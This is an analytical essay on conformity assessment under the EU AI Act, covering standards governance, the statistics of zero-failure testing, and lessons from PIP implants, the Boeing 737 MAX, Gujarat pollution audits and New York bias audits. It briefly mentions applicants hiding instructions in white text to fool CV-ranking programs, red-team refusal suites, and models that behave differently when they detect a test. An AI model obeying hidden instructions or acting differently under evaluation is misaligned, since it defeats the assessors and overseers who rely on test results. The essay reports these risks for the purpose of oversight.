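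There are reasonable arguments for process standards. Bisconti and Galisai point out that a single evaluation at launch goes out of date, because the same model can give different outputs from the same input and providers update models often. Good procedures can also help with harms that nobody foresaw, since a company that handles complaints well may notice such a harm after twenty complaints instead of two hundred.

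Standards could also become somewhat more performance-based without fixing thresholds. Bisconti and Galisai propose defining reproducibility as the stability of measured properties. A laboratory would repeat a test under controlled variations and report how much the results differed. They would also require confidence intervals for safety-relevant figures and, where nobody knows a safe threshold, a gradual release with monitoring. Such a report would give an assessor information about the program itself, which a list of procedures can't provide.

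### The dispute over who writes the rules

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained to the European Ombudsman about JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC. Although CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, the EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and the group argued that people who write law should work in the open. It wanted the committee to publish its minutes and name its experts' employers, and it wanted consultants to disclose their clients. It also said that a few large companies dominate the work.

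The European Commission couldn't say whom the experts work for. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each of them, and a code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about one another's identity or affiliation. The Commission relied on a 2025 questionnaire, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence of balance, because outsiders can't easily check the results, which are on the committee's own platform, and an "independent" may well have corporate clients. Counting the experts also doesn't show which of them have time to write the drafts.

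Some evidence counts against the claim that big technology firms have captured the committee. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, chairs the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. The EU helps to fund participation by such groups, giving an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer body ANEC and €366,000 to the trade unions, though these sums cover all their standards work, not just AI.

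The Commission mainly argues that JTC 21 needs people who have built AI systems, which most legislators have not. If the committee adopted the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to the Commission's expert groups, companies that sell AI could not take part. The argument is persuasive for questions such as how to test a network against manipulated images. It is much weaker for deciding how unequal a shortlist may be, because an engineer's opinion on that deserves no more weight than a job applicant's.

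Another grievance is that people have to pay to read the standards. Germany's standards body, DIN (2026), offered the bilingual draft of EN 18286 at prices from €149.80, a significant sum for a rejected applicant, though not for a manufacturer. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts this for standards with a reference, but not for drafts or minutes. Tamponi and colleagues observe that academics often use their own definitions of robustness because they can't freely read the official one.

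The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission subjects standards to meaningful substantive review before approving them. She also urged it to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers, so the Commission already knows something about a standard before the finished text arrives. It checks whether the standard fits the law, but says it has no power to interfere in technical content beyond that. A tolerance for discrimination would formally count as technical content, even if it was not technical in substance.

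That leaves the public enquiry as the main opportunity for outsiders to object, and the emergency measures of 2025 weakened it. When a draft skips the formal vote, the committee addresses enquiry comments in the next version of the standard. If an equality body objected to a clause on bias during the enquiry, the clause could therefore gain a presumption of conformity before the committee responded.

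## What testing before release can show about rare and unforeseen failures

An auditor who checks a firm's procedures against EN 18286 can confirm that the firm tests its CV-ranking program, but only the test results show how often the program fails. Article 9(8) of the AI Act requires providers to test a high-risk system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. Firms have to set the thresholds before testing because a firm that has seen its results can always choose a threshold that the system meets.

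Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The provider must declare the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use, and the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks. Neither Article 15 nor Article 9, which requires testing against "probabilistic thresholds", sets a number. Both "fewer than 1 wrongful rejection in 100" and "fewer than 1 in 10,000" are probabilistic thresholds.

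*Governance-as-Code* (2026) proposes a way for providers to fill the gap. The provider declares a threshold, justifies it, and calculates it as follows:

Threshold = the higher of (a floor for the field) and (the level claimed in the technical file − the largest tolerable loss)

If the CV-ranking firm claims that its program handles 97 percent of altered CVs correctly and allows for a loss of two points, its threshold is 95 percent, which is above the 90 percent floor for its field. An assessor can check the 95 percent figure. If the firm claimed only 91 percent, the same allowance would give 89, so the floor would set the threshold at 90. The floor would come from a published benchmark or, once there is one, a harmonised standard on accuracy.

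### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the firm chooses a threshold, tests its program on n CVs and finds no failures. Let p be the true probability that the program fails on a CV. The chance that it passes all n tests is:

(1 − p)^n

The usual convention is to rule out any p for which a clean result would have had less than a 5 percent chance. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper bound:

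p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. A provider that has seen no failures can use it to put an upper bound on their probability instead of assuming that the probability is zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes that medical researchers have recommended reporting such bounds for surgical and other complications that have not yet occurred.

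Suppose employers now put two million CVs a year through the program, twice the earlier figure. The bound then works out like this:

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 20,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 200 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 20 |

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000 takes exactly 29,956 tests without a failure. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, and the test can't distinguish these cases. If the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, failures affect 200 applicants a year, even though the program passed a test far larger than most.

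Tests of this size take a lot of work because someone has to decide the right answer for each case. If a recruiter needs ten minutes to judge each CV, 30,000 CVs take 5,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work. Testing for failures that are ten times rarer takes ten times as much work.

Makers of heart valves and pacemakers use the same formula, which they call the success-run theorem. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025) reports that for a high-risk inspection, manufacturers typically want 95 percent confidence that it catches 99 percent of defects. That takes 299 trials without a miss, which can be difficult because defective parts are rare and manufacturers sometimes have to make artificial ones. Since inspections of devices that keep people alive commonly use a threshold of 1 miss in 100, it is hard to argue that Article 9(8) obviously requires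 1 in 10,000 for recruitment software. However, a later inspection may catch a faulty valve, while a rejected applicant usually gets no second check.

Each failure during testing increases the number of tests the firm needs. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 47,000 tests if one fails and 63,000 if two do. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates control programs in simulation, makes the same calculation for a looser limit of 5 percent. If no run fails, 45 runs are enough to show with 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is below that limit, but the number needed rises quickly as the observed rate approaches it. The paper recommends testing in stages and continuing only while a pass remains feasible.

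A firm that fails may instead repair the program and test it again with fresh CVs. Repairing it is good engineering, but each test gives a program that is still at the limit another 5 percent chance of passing by luck. Over ten tests, the chance that it passes at least once is about 40 percent. An assessor therefore needs to know how many tests the firm ran as well as the result of the last one.

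*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to eight published test suites for AI models, mostly collections of harmful requests that a model should refuse. Seven were large enough to detect a failure rate of 1 in 100 reliably, but none was large enough to do so for 1 in 1,000. A model that fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts has a 59 percent chance of a perfect score on AdvBench, a widely cited suite of 520 prompts. Kaur argues that such tests still have some value, and the arithmetic supports her, since a perfect score on 520 prompts is strong evidence against common failures, even though it is almost no evidence against rare ones.

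### Changed populations, attackers and repeated errors

The bound holds only if the test cases come from the same population as real use, the trials are independent, and the tester recognises a failure when it happens. A firm can meet the first condition when it runs the test but no longer meet it a year later. Suppose applicants start using a new kind of CV that didn't exist when the firm collected its test data. If the new kind makes up 5 percent of next year's two million CVs and the program fails on 1 in 50 of those, it will cause 2,000 failures, ten times as many as the certified bound allows.

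Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system is tested on and those it receives in use. Kaur shows that finding no failures in one population puts no upper limit on failures in another without a justified assumption linking the two. In the worst case, every failure involves a type of input the test hardly included. She also compared two suites of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale of textual similarity, the test prompts scored about 0.18 against one another and under 0.06 against the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary users, so the suites may still resemble what attackers send.

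The program can also change while the applicants stay the same. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* considers hiring tools that use another company's language model to read and score CVs. If that company updates the model, the scores may change, and the hiring firm's test results then describe an earlier version of the tool. The firm remains legally responsible for conformity, but the model's developer is only required to give it high-level documentation. The toolkit suggests version control, a fallback and monitoring for unusual output.

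Attackers deliberately choose inputs that differ from ordinary use, so tests on ordinary inputs can miss the failures they cause. Article 15(5) requires resilience against poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and other attacks. A random sample of last year's applicants may not include anyone who hid instructions in white text. If only one CV in a million would fool the program, a test on 30,000 ordinary CVs will probably miss the flaw, but an applicant who discovers the trick can use it every time and publish it for others.

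For rare failures, a skilled attempt to break the system is much better evidence than a longer list of prompts. In Kaur's example, a team of testers would break an unsafe system 90 percent of the time and a safe one 10 percent of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall ninefold. If the unsafe system fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 and the safe one on 1 in 2,000, a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds as much. The testers have to establish the 90 percent figure by trying their methods on a system known to be vulnerable, which companies rarely report doing. A hundred related attempts count as one trial, because each attempt builds on the last.

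Ordinary tests overlap too. The firm might produce its 30,000 CVs from 1,200 templates, with 25 variations of each. If the program reads one variation correctly, it will probably read the others correctly as well. Statisticians estimate the loss of information with the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of cases per template and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the 30,000 CVs carry about as much information as 8,800 independent ones. This weakens the claim from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 3,000. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a model that includes the correlation directly.

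Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, so a test that finds no failures may show only how they behave during testing.

### Failures that nobody recognises

A tester has to decide what counts as a failure before counting any. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) repeatedly sends prompts to language models and estimates the number of failures in use by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. It uses three definitions of failure: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus failures to refuse, and both of these plus gibberish. A wider definition can only raise the count, so the choice of definition allows the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues describe.

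In recruitment, the tester may not know the right answer. If 1 CV in 5,000 lists the nursing diploma from the college that closed, a test on 300 CVs has only about a 6 percent chance of including one. A test on 30,000 would include about six, but if the recruiters who judge the answers have never heard of the college either, they will mark all six low rankings as correct. The firm will then report no failures in 30,000 tests, even though about 400 applications a year will receive the wrong score.

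More CVs of the same kind, judged by the same people, would not help. The firm needs someone who knows nursing qualifications, but it has no particular reason to ask for one.

### Which errors count as inaccuracy

Even for a well-known failure, the choice of metric can determine whether a system passes. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) examines four choices behind any claim of accuracy: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and where to set the threshold. This legal and technical analysis follows each choice through published work on software that detects melanoma.

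Melanoma is so rare that a program could tell everyone they are healthy and score about as well as an app advertised as 99.8 percent accurate. The table shows three hypothetical programs that each examine 10,000 people, 20 of whom have melanoma.

| Program | Melanomas found | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always answers "healthy" | 0 | 0 | 99.8% | 0% | None to measure |
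| B: cautious | 18 | 480 | 95.2% | 90% | 3.6% |
| C: selective | 10 | 30 | 99.6% | 50% | 25% |

Recall is the share of real melanomas that the program finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are right. The useless program has the highest accuracy. A developer can choose between the programs by counting a missed melanoma as U times as bad as a false alarm. Program A is then best if U is below 3, C if U is between 3 and about 56, and B if U is higher. The developer can't derive U from statistics, because it expresses how many needless appointments are as bad as one missed cancer. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that some people reject the comparison altogether.

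Choosing the test data requires similar judgements. A developer may match the test set to the population by sex and by ethnicity separately and still have too few black women to measure how well the program works for them. If photographs of the same patient appear in both the training and test data, the program can seem better at examining new patients than it is. The threshold for an acceptable score depends on what the program replaces. Software that takes over a dermatologist's check-ups should presumably do better than the dermatologist, while a lower score may be enough for a tool that helps a family doctor decide whom to refer.

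Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect harmonised standards to leave most of these choices to providers. They recommend that providers report metrics separately and document the value judgements behind them. This would help an assessor considerably, because a file that reported only 99.8 percent accuracy would omit everything that distinguishes program A from program C. But the assessor would still have no value of U with which to overrule the provider.

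### A self-certification from start to finish

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, assessed a real program that recognises emotions in faces and controls RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes according to the viewer's expression. They used a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, and covered two of the catalogue's six dimensions, reliability and fairness.

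The original software was no longer in development, so the test used a rebuilt version as a baseline. It chose between anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right 53.88 percent of the time. Its average confidence was only about 27 percent, barely above the 25 percent that an even spread over four emotions would give. The accuracy figure did not show this, and an assessor who read only the earlier documentation would have missed it. The training images also came with no information on age, sex or race, so nobody could check for bias.

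The team then enlarged the network from about 1,700 adjustable parameters to over 300,000, added a third set of face images, and labelled the images by demographic group. Accuracy and average confidence rose to 68.19 percent and 78.7 percent respectively, with accuracy above the team's minimum of 60 percent. The two versions used different data, so the comparison is only approximate.

| Test condition or group | Accuracy of the improved version |
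|---|---|
| All test images | 68.19% |
| Women | 69.78% |
| Men | 66.22% |
| People aged 70 and over | 45.61% |
| Blurred images | 54.89% |

The largest gap between racial groups was 7.85 percentage points, which the team judged acceptable without a legal figure to compare it with. The result for older people was far below the 60 percent minimum, but that minimum applied to the average. Autischer and colleagues couldn't find more images of people over 70, and they left the gap because older people weren't the installation's main audience. They add that the gap would need to be fixed before the system was put to a different use.

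The higher confidence is also less reassuring than it seems. If both averages cover the same images, the program's average confidence now exceeds its accuracy by about ten points. A test comparing confidence with accuracy would have checked for this gap directly.

Autischer and colleagues stress that their exercise is not a conformity assessment under the Act. The same people built the system and judged it. Still, it is good evidence that testing finds problems which paperwork misses, though all of those problems were common. A few hundred images are enough to find the weaknesses of a program that is wrong about a third of the time, but the study has little bearing on failures that occur once in 10,000.

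### Letting an authority set the failure rate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority, rather than the provider, set the highest acceptable probability of failure. The authority would also set the range of conditions that the system must handle. The developer would then have to show statistically that the system's probability of failure stays below that limit. The method needs only the system's outputs, so an assessor could repeat it without access to the model's internals.

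For a car's emergency braking system, the calculation would go roughly as follows:

1. Take a photograph in which the network correctly detects a pedestrian, and make many slightly altered copies, for example with glare or a scratched lens.
2. Record the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer for each copy.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal curve, and transform them if they don't.
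4. Use the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would win.
5. Repeat this for many photographs, average the results and add a margin of error.

Levy and Perl cite an earlier comparison on small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, where failures could be counted exactly. The statistical estimates were within 1 percent of the exact counts and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact counts took hours. When a language model was given text with typing errors, the scores often failed the check in step 3, so the formal guarantee no longer applied, although the estimates were still close.

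Levy and Perl use the braking system as an illustration and report no measured results for it. They take its limit of one failure in a billion hours of operation from aviation, and propose dividing this allowed failure rate among causes such as glare, scratches and sensor noise. An estimate that is off by up to 1 percentage point is useful when the failure rate is 5 percent, but an error of that size is ten million times larger than one in a billion.

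The margin in step 5 is a further obstacle. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires at least this many photographs for a margin t and an error probability α:

n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

If t is one in a billion and α is 1 percent, n is about 2.3 × 10^18 photographs. The zero-failure bound would still require 4.6 billion tests without a failure. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative. They rightly present the ability to calculate n in advance as an advantage, but here the calculation shows that nobody could do the test.

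Step 4 can produce tiny probabilities from a modest sample because the curve extends beyond the data. Step 3 checks the curve only where scores were observed, so if the real curve is slightly thicker at its far end, the estimate could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. The framework therefore suits moderate failure rates much better than the aviation figure. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks, fairness and conditions outside the agreed range, and warn that sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. Whether or not the statistics hold, their proposal improves the order of decisions, because someone accountable to the public would have to state the tolerable failure rate before the developer saw the results.

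### A failure rate with an expiry date

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, would change what a finding of conformity asserts. At present a provider declares that its system conforms. Under his proposal, the CV-ranking firm would file something closer to this:

- **Version:** the exact program, model, settings and instructions that the firm tested.
- **Cases:** the expected mix of CVs, by occupation, language and format.
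- **Limit:** a failure rate below 5 percent on that mix.
- **Confidence:** a test that would pass a program at the limit no more than 2.5 percent of the time.
- **Expiry:** a fixed number of rankings, after which the firm must test again.
- **Fallback:** what employers do if the claim lapses or monitoring raises an alarm, such as reading the CVs themselves.

With those numbers, a test on 400 CVs allows at most 11 failures. deVadoss chose the 5 percent limit for his simulations and doesn't recommend it for recruitment.

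He contrasts this with the Act, where he finds no stated confidence level and no expiry. He is right about expiry for self-assessed systems, but a notified body's certificate does expire.

A more exact claim also gives a firm more specific ways to cheat, and much of the proposal deals with these. For example, the firm could describe its customers' CVs as easier for its program to handle than they are. In 500 simulated markets, letting firms choose the description freely raised an unacceptable system's chance of certification from 0.2 percent to about 46 percent. A large enough penalty for descriptions contradicted by real use brought the chance back to about 0.2 percent. deVadoss would also have an independent auditor secretly choose test cases from ordinary use and reveal the selection afterwards, so that neither the firm nor its program could adapt to them in advance.

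Frequent updates create a harder problem, since every new version needs a new claim. deVadoss simulated 24 rounds of certification, which a firm that updates its program monthly would reach in two years. Some of the simulated versions were exactly at the limit. When each round used the same standard, at least one of these versions passed in 23 percent of the simulations. Halving the permitted error each round reduced this to 1 percent, but only 21 percent of good versions then passed.

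His results on small groups matter most for discrimination. Suppose 1 percent of applicants belong to a group for which the program fails 15 percent of the time, while it fails 2 percent of the time for everyone else. The overall failure rate is 2.13 percent, well below the limit. The program passes a test on 400 applicants 85 percent of the time and almost always passes a test on 1,600, so enlarging the test makes a pass more likely. To certify the program separately for the group, the firm needs to test it on about 312 members. If it can't identify them in advance, it has to search about 31,200 applications to find that many.

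All of this evidence comes from simulations rather than tests of real AI systems. DeVadoss also leaves open how to get an independent judgment of whether each sampled decision was a failure, and how to account for a system that changes the population it serves, as when applicants learn to tailor their applications to the program. His secret sampling has a further limitation for conformity assessment because it relies on cases from ordinary use, while the Act requires testing before release.

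### Testing on real cases before release

A silent trial would partly solve that last problem. Zanon Diaz and colleagues propose one for medical device factories. The AI would inspect every part for two or three months with its results hidden, while human inspectors continued to make the decisions. Article 9(7) allows testing in real-world conditions, subject to Article 60. The CV-ranking firm could run its program in the background at several employers and compare the program's rankings with the recruiters' decisions.

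Together with the other proposals, this would narrow several gaps in the evidence, though by different amounts:

| Gap | What would narrow it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| The Act sets no failure rate | A limit fixed by an authority before the test | The political choice of limit |
| Test CVs differ from real ones | A silent trial or a secret sample | Changes after the trial |
| An average hides a small group | A separate test for each named group | Groups that nobody thought to name |
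| Applicants try to fool the program | Independent attempts to break it | Tricks that the testers didn't know |
| The failure is very rare | A larger test | Cost, which rises tenfold with each factor of ten |

A silent trial might even uncover the fault involving the nursing diploma. A recruiter who trained at the closed college could shortlist a nurse whom the program had ranked near the bottom, and someone reviewing the disagreements could ask why. The trial would have to include that recruiter's hospital, and the reviewer would have to suspect the program rather than the recruiter. Nobody can calculate the probability of that in advance, so if a trial found no such fault, the firm couldn't use the result to set an upper bound on the faults it had missed.

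## What certification has caught and missed in other fields

The Act's conformity assessment is still untried, but other industries have relied on files, audits and certificates for decades. Courts, accident investigators and economists have examined some of the failures. A French manufacturer deceived its certifier about the contents of its breast implants. US authorities approved a Boeing airliner based on a mistaken assumption about how pilots would react to a fault. Auditors in Gujarat and employers in New York City had little reason to report the truth. Larger test samples, the usual remedy for rare failures, would have helped little in any of these cases.

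### Fraud: the PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, to assess its quality system and the design of its silicone implants. The design file named an approved gel from Nusil. From October 2002, PIP filled many implants with an unapproved gel of its own. TÜV Rheinland renewed its approval of the quality system that month, and again in 2004 and 2007. In March 2010, the French medical regulator inspected PIP for two days and found the unapproved gel. The gel could cause inflammation, and the implants were at risk of rupturing early, so the health ministry advised women to have them removed.

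One of those women, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany for €40,000. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*, the notified body visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit in advance, and never inspected the company's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. A German appeal court had found this sufficient because nothing had suggested improper production.

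The Court of Justice held that the directive on medical devices imposed no general obligation on notified bodies to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records. But a notified body has to decide whether a certificate can remain valid, and it can't do so if it is free to ignore evidence that a device may not comply. The Court therefore found that notified bodies have a "duty to be alert" and, when they have such evidence, must take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations. The Court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), adds that notified bodies exist to protect the end users of devices, but that national law determines when the bodies are liable to those users.

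The French courts then disagreed for years over whether there had been such evidence. A court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, and an appeal court reversed that judgment in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018 and sent the case to Paris, according to a notice from the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021). In a parallel case, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence ruled against TÜV Rheinland in 2021. It admitted the claims of 13,456 women and upheld provisional payments of €3,000 for anxiety, according to the court's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021).

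The judges were persuaded because PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants that year, as many as in the previous three years combined. The Cour de cassation, in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), agreed that this was an obvious anomaly and justified an unannounced visit. The auditors had checked the purchasing department, and although PIP had deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its computer records, it had left the Nusil figures untouched. PIP's employees hid the gel only when they knew an audit was coming, so a surprise visit would have exposed them. The auditors could also have asked the supplier how much gel it had delivered.

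The court upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had breached its duties. It sent the question of damages to an appeal court in Lyon, because the judges in Aix had held TÜV Rheinland responsible for certified implants from April 2001, before the fraud began. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two further rulings, from January and June 2024, that a certifier may be liable for not making inspections the circumstances called for.

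In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland says that it was a victim of the fraud, as the criminal courts confirmed, and that its job was to verify procedures, not to test finished products. It also argued in court that PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other makers' until late 2009. If that is right, a certifier that relied on injury statistics would have seen no sign of a problem for seven years.

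Under the AI Act, a notified body can obtain data, run its own tests and suspend a certificate. The Court of Justice based the duty to be alert partly on a similar power to suspend, so it would probably find the same duty in the Act. But Annex VII doesn't mention unannounced visits, which the old directive on medical devices expressly allowed. A 2013 EU recommendation covered unannounced audits of device makers but created no new obligations. No notified body assesses CV-ranking programs, so the duty wouldn't apply to them.

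Swapping an AI model differs from PIP's fraud in how it can be detected. PIP's fraud left a trace in its purchases because 20,000 implants need a certain quantity of gel, whereas a provider that swaps its model after the assessment may not have to buy anything. But an assessor with access to the running program can compare the model's digital fingerprint with that of the model originally assessed.

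A harder problem is that a model that behaves differently when it detects a test can mislead an assessor without anyone at the provider intending it, whereas PIP's staff had to decide to hide the gel before each audit. A surprise visit to the provider's office wouldn't help. Finding the approved model in use is also less reassuring than finding the approved gel, because the approved model may itself undervalue a nursing diploma.

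### A wrong assumption: the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had a program called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply. The safety assessment relied on the pilots to recognise and counteract any mistaken activation. In October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed after taking off from Jakarta, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after leaving Addis Ababa. The two accidents killed all 346 people on board, as the Flight Safety Foundation recounts in *'A Gap'*.

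The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Engineers had used it in the functional hazard assessment, where they list the ways each aircraft function can fail and judge how serious each failure would be. The NTSB found that the pilots in both accidents had not responded as assumed. They had faced several alarms and alerts at once, which did not prompt them to carry out the correct procedure immediately. Boeing had run simulator tests in 2016 but, according to Aerospace America, had not tested how pilots would respond to all the possible alerts together.

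The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, shared Boeing's mistake. In a letter to the agency, the NTSB criticised the assumptions about pilots in the FAA's own guidance. A manufacturer could therefore follow the guidance and still misjudge the hazard. Harmonised standards under the AI Act could also contain a wrong assumption, and the presumption of conformity would then protect a provider that followed them until somebody disproved the assumption.

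A short calculation shows how much can depend on the human part of a safety case:

Probability of a crash = P(fault) × P(crew fails to recover, given the fault)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the fault occurs on one flight in a million. If one crew in 1,000 fails to recover, there is one crash in a billion flights. If half of all crews fail, there is one in two million, which is 500 times as many. More tests of the software alone wouldn't have helped, because they improve the estimate of how often the fault occurs, and the mistake was in the estimate of how often crews fail to recover.

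Providers of AI systems make similar assumptions whenever they count on human oversight. The CV-ranking firm's safety case assumed that human reviewers would catch 80 percent of 1,000 wrongful rejections a year, leaving 200. If recruiters hurry and mostly accept the program's answer, they might catch only 20 percent. That would leave 800 qualified applicants wrongly rejected each year, well above the firm's own limit of 500, but its file would still give the figure as 200.

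The Act addresses this danger. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output. Article 9 requires providers to evaluate foreseeable misuse and consider the knowledge and training they can expect deployers to have. Neither article requires the firm to measure how often recruiters catch mistakes.

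The silent trial that Zanon Diaz and colleagues propose wouldn't measure it either, because it hides the program's results from the people whose reactions matter. A better test would follow the NTSB's reasoning that manufacturers should examine how people respond to everything they will face at once. The firm could give recruiters a normal day's workload, insert some rankings it knows are wrong, and count how many the recruiters correct.

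Aviation also has advantages that recruitment lacks. Pilots hold licences and train on common procedures, so one assumption about their behaviour can roughly fit them all, whereas every employer has its own habits. Crashes are impossible to overlook, and public investigators examined both accidents, which happened less than five months apart. A false assumption that recruiters check the rankings carefully could go unnoticed for years, because the applicants it harms have no reason to suspect that a recruiter should have corrected their score.

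### Weak incentives: pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, certain polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, whom they choose and pay. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and risked losing their licence over inaccurate reports. Yet regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants in two industrial regions and randomly put about half under new rules for two years:

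| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year, whatever the result |
| Rechecks | Very little oversight | An independent team repeats 20 percent of the readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, fees from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

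The usual fee was less than the estimated 40,000 rupees that it cost to fully audit a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study. Many auditors evidently didn't take all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues sent independent engineers to plants under both systems to check the auditors' readings. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the engineers found that 59 percent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

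The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the plants where the researchers had assigned them. This is strong evidence that the incentives, not the auditors' character, made the difference. Duflo and colleagues can't separate the effects of assignment, pay and rechecks because they introduced all three together. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus contributed.

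Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, but the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to uneven enforcement. The regulator threatened to close the plant or had its power cut off in over 70 percent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where a reading was only slightly above it. Honest audits reduced pollution where the regulator was likely to punish a bad result.

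Evidence from finance supports the same conclusion. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of a credit rating agency where the team that monitored existing ratings judged risky debt more accurately than the team that handled new business. Another study compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

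Under Annex VII of the AI Act, the provider chooses and pays its notified body, much as plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. A provider may not apply to two bodies at once, which makes it harder to shop around, but it can still start with the body that has the most lenient reputation. For systems the AI Office supervises, the Commission presumably chooses the assessor, but the provider still pays.

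The Act could also require an authority to assign assessors, set their fees and repeat a sample of their tests. Gujarat's experience suggests that the repeat tests are the hardest part to keep. 3ie, a research funder, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that the state adopted random assignment and fixed fees in 2015 but still hadn't introduced on-site rechecks four years later. Two other Indian states considered the reform but let their plants certify themselves instead, which is also the Act's rule for recruitment software.

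Rechecks would be harder for AI. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet, usually within a couple of weeks, and compare it with a legal limit. Two honest assessors of a CV-ranking program might disagree because they chose different measures of fairness, so disagreement wouldn't show that either had deliberately distorted the result. Agreement could also mislead, because if a bonus depended on matching the second assessor, both would have a reason to run the conventional tests and neither would gain by asking about a closed nursing college.

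### New York City's bias audits

New York City has tried mandatory audits on hiring software itself. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races:

Impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

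If a program shortlists women half as often as men, the ratio of their shortlisting rates is 0.5. As a rule of thumb, American regulators suspect discrimination when this ratio is below 0.8.

*Null Compliance* (2024) recorded what 391 employers had published and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Consumer Reports, in *New Research*, reports 14 audits and 12 notices among 267 employers, about the same rate. Nobody can tell how many of the others broke the law. An employer is exempt if its tool doesn't play a large enough part in the decision, and the employer judges this for itself. A missing audit may therefore mean that the employer uses no such tool, relies mainly on human judgement, or is ignoring the law.

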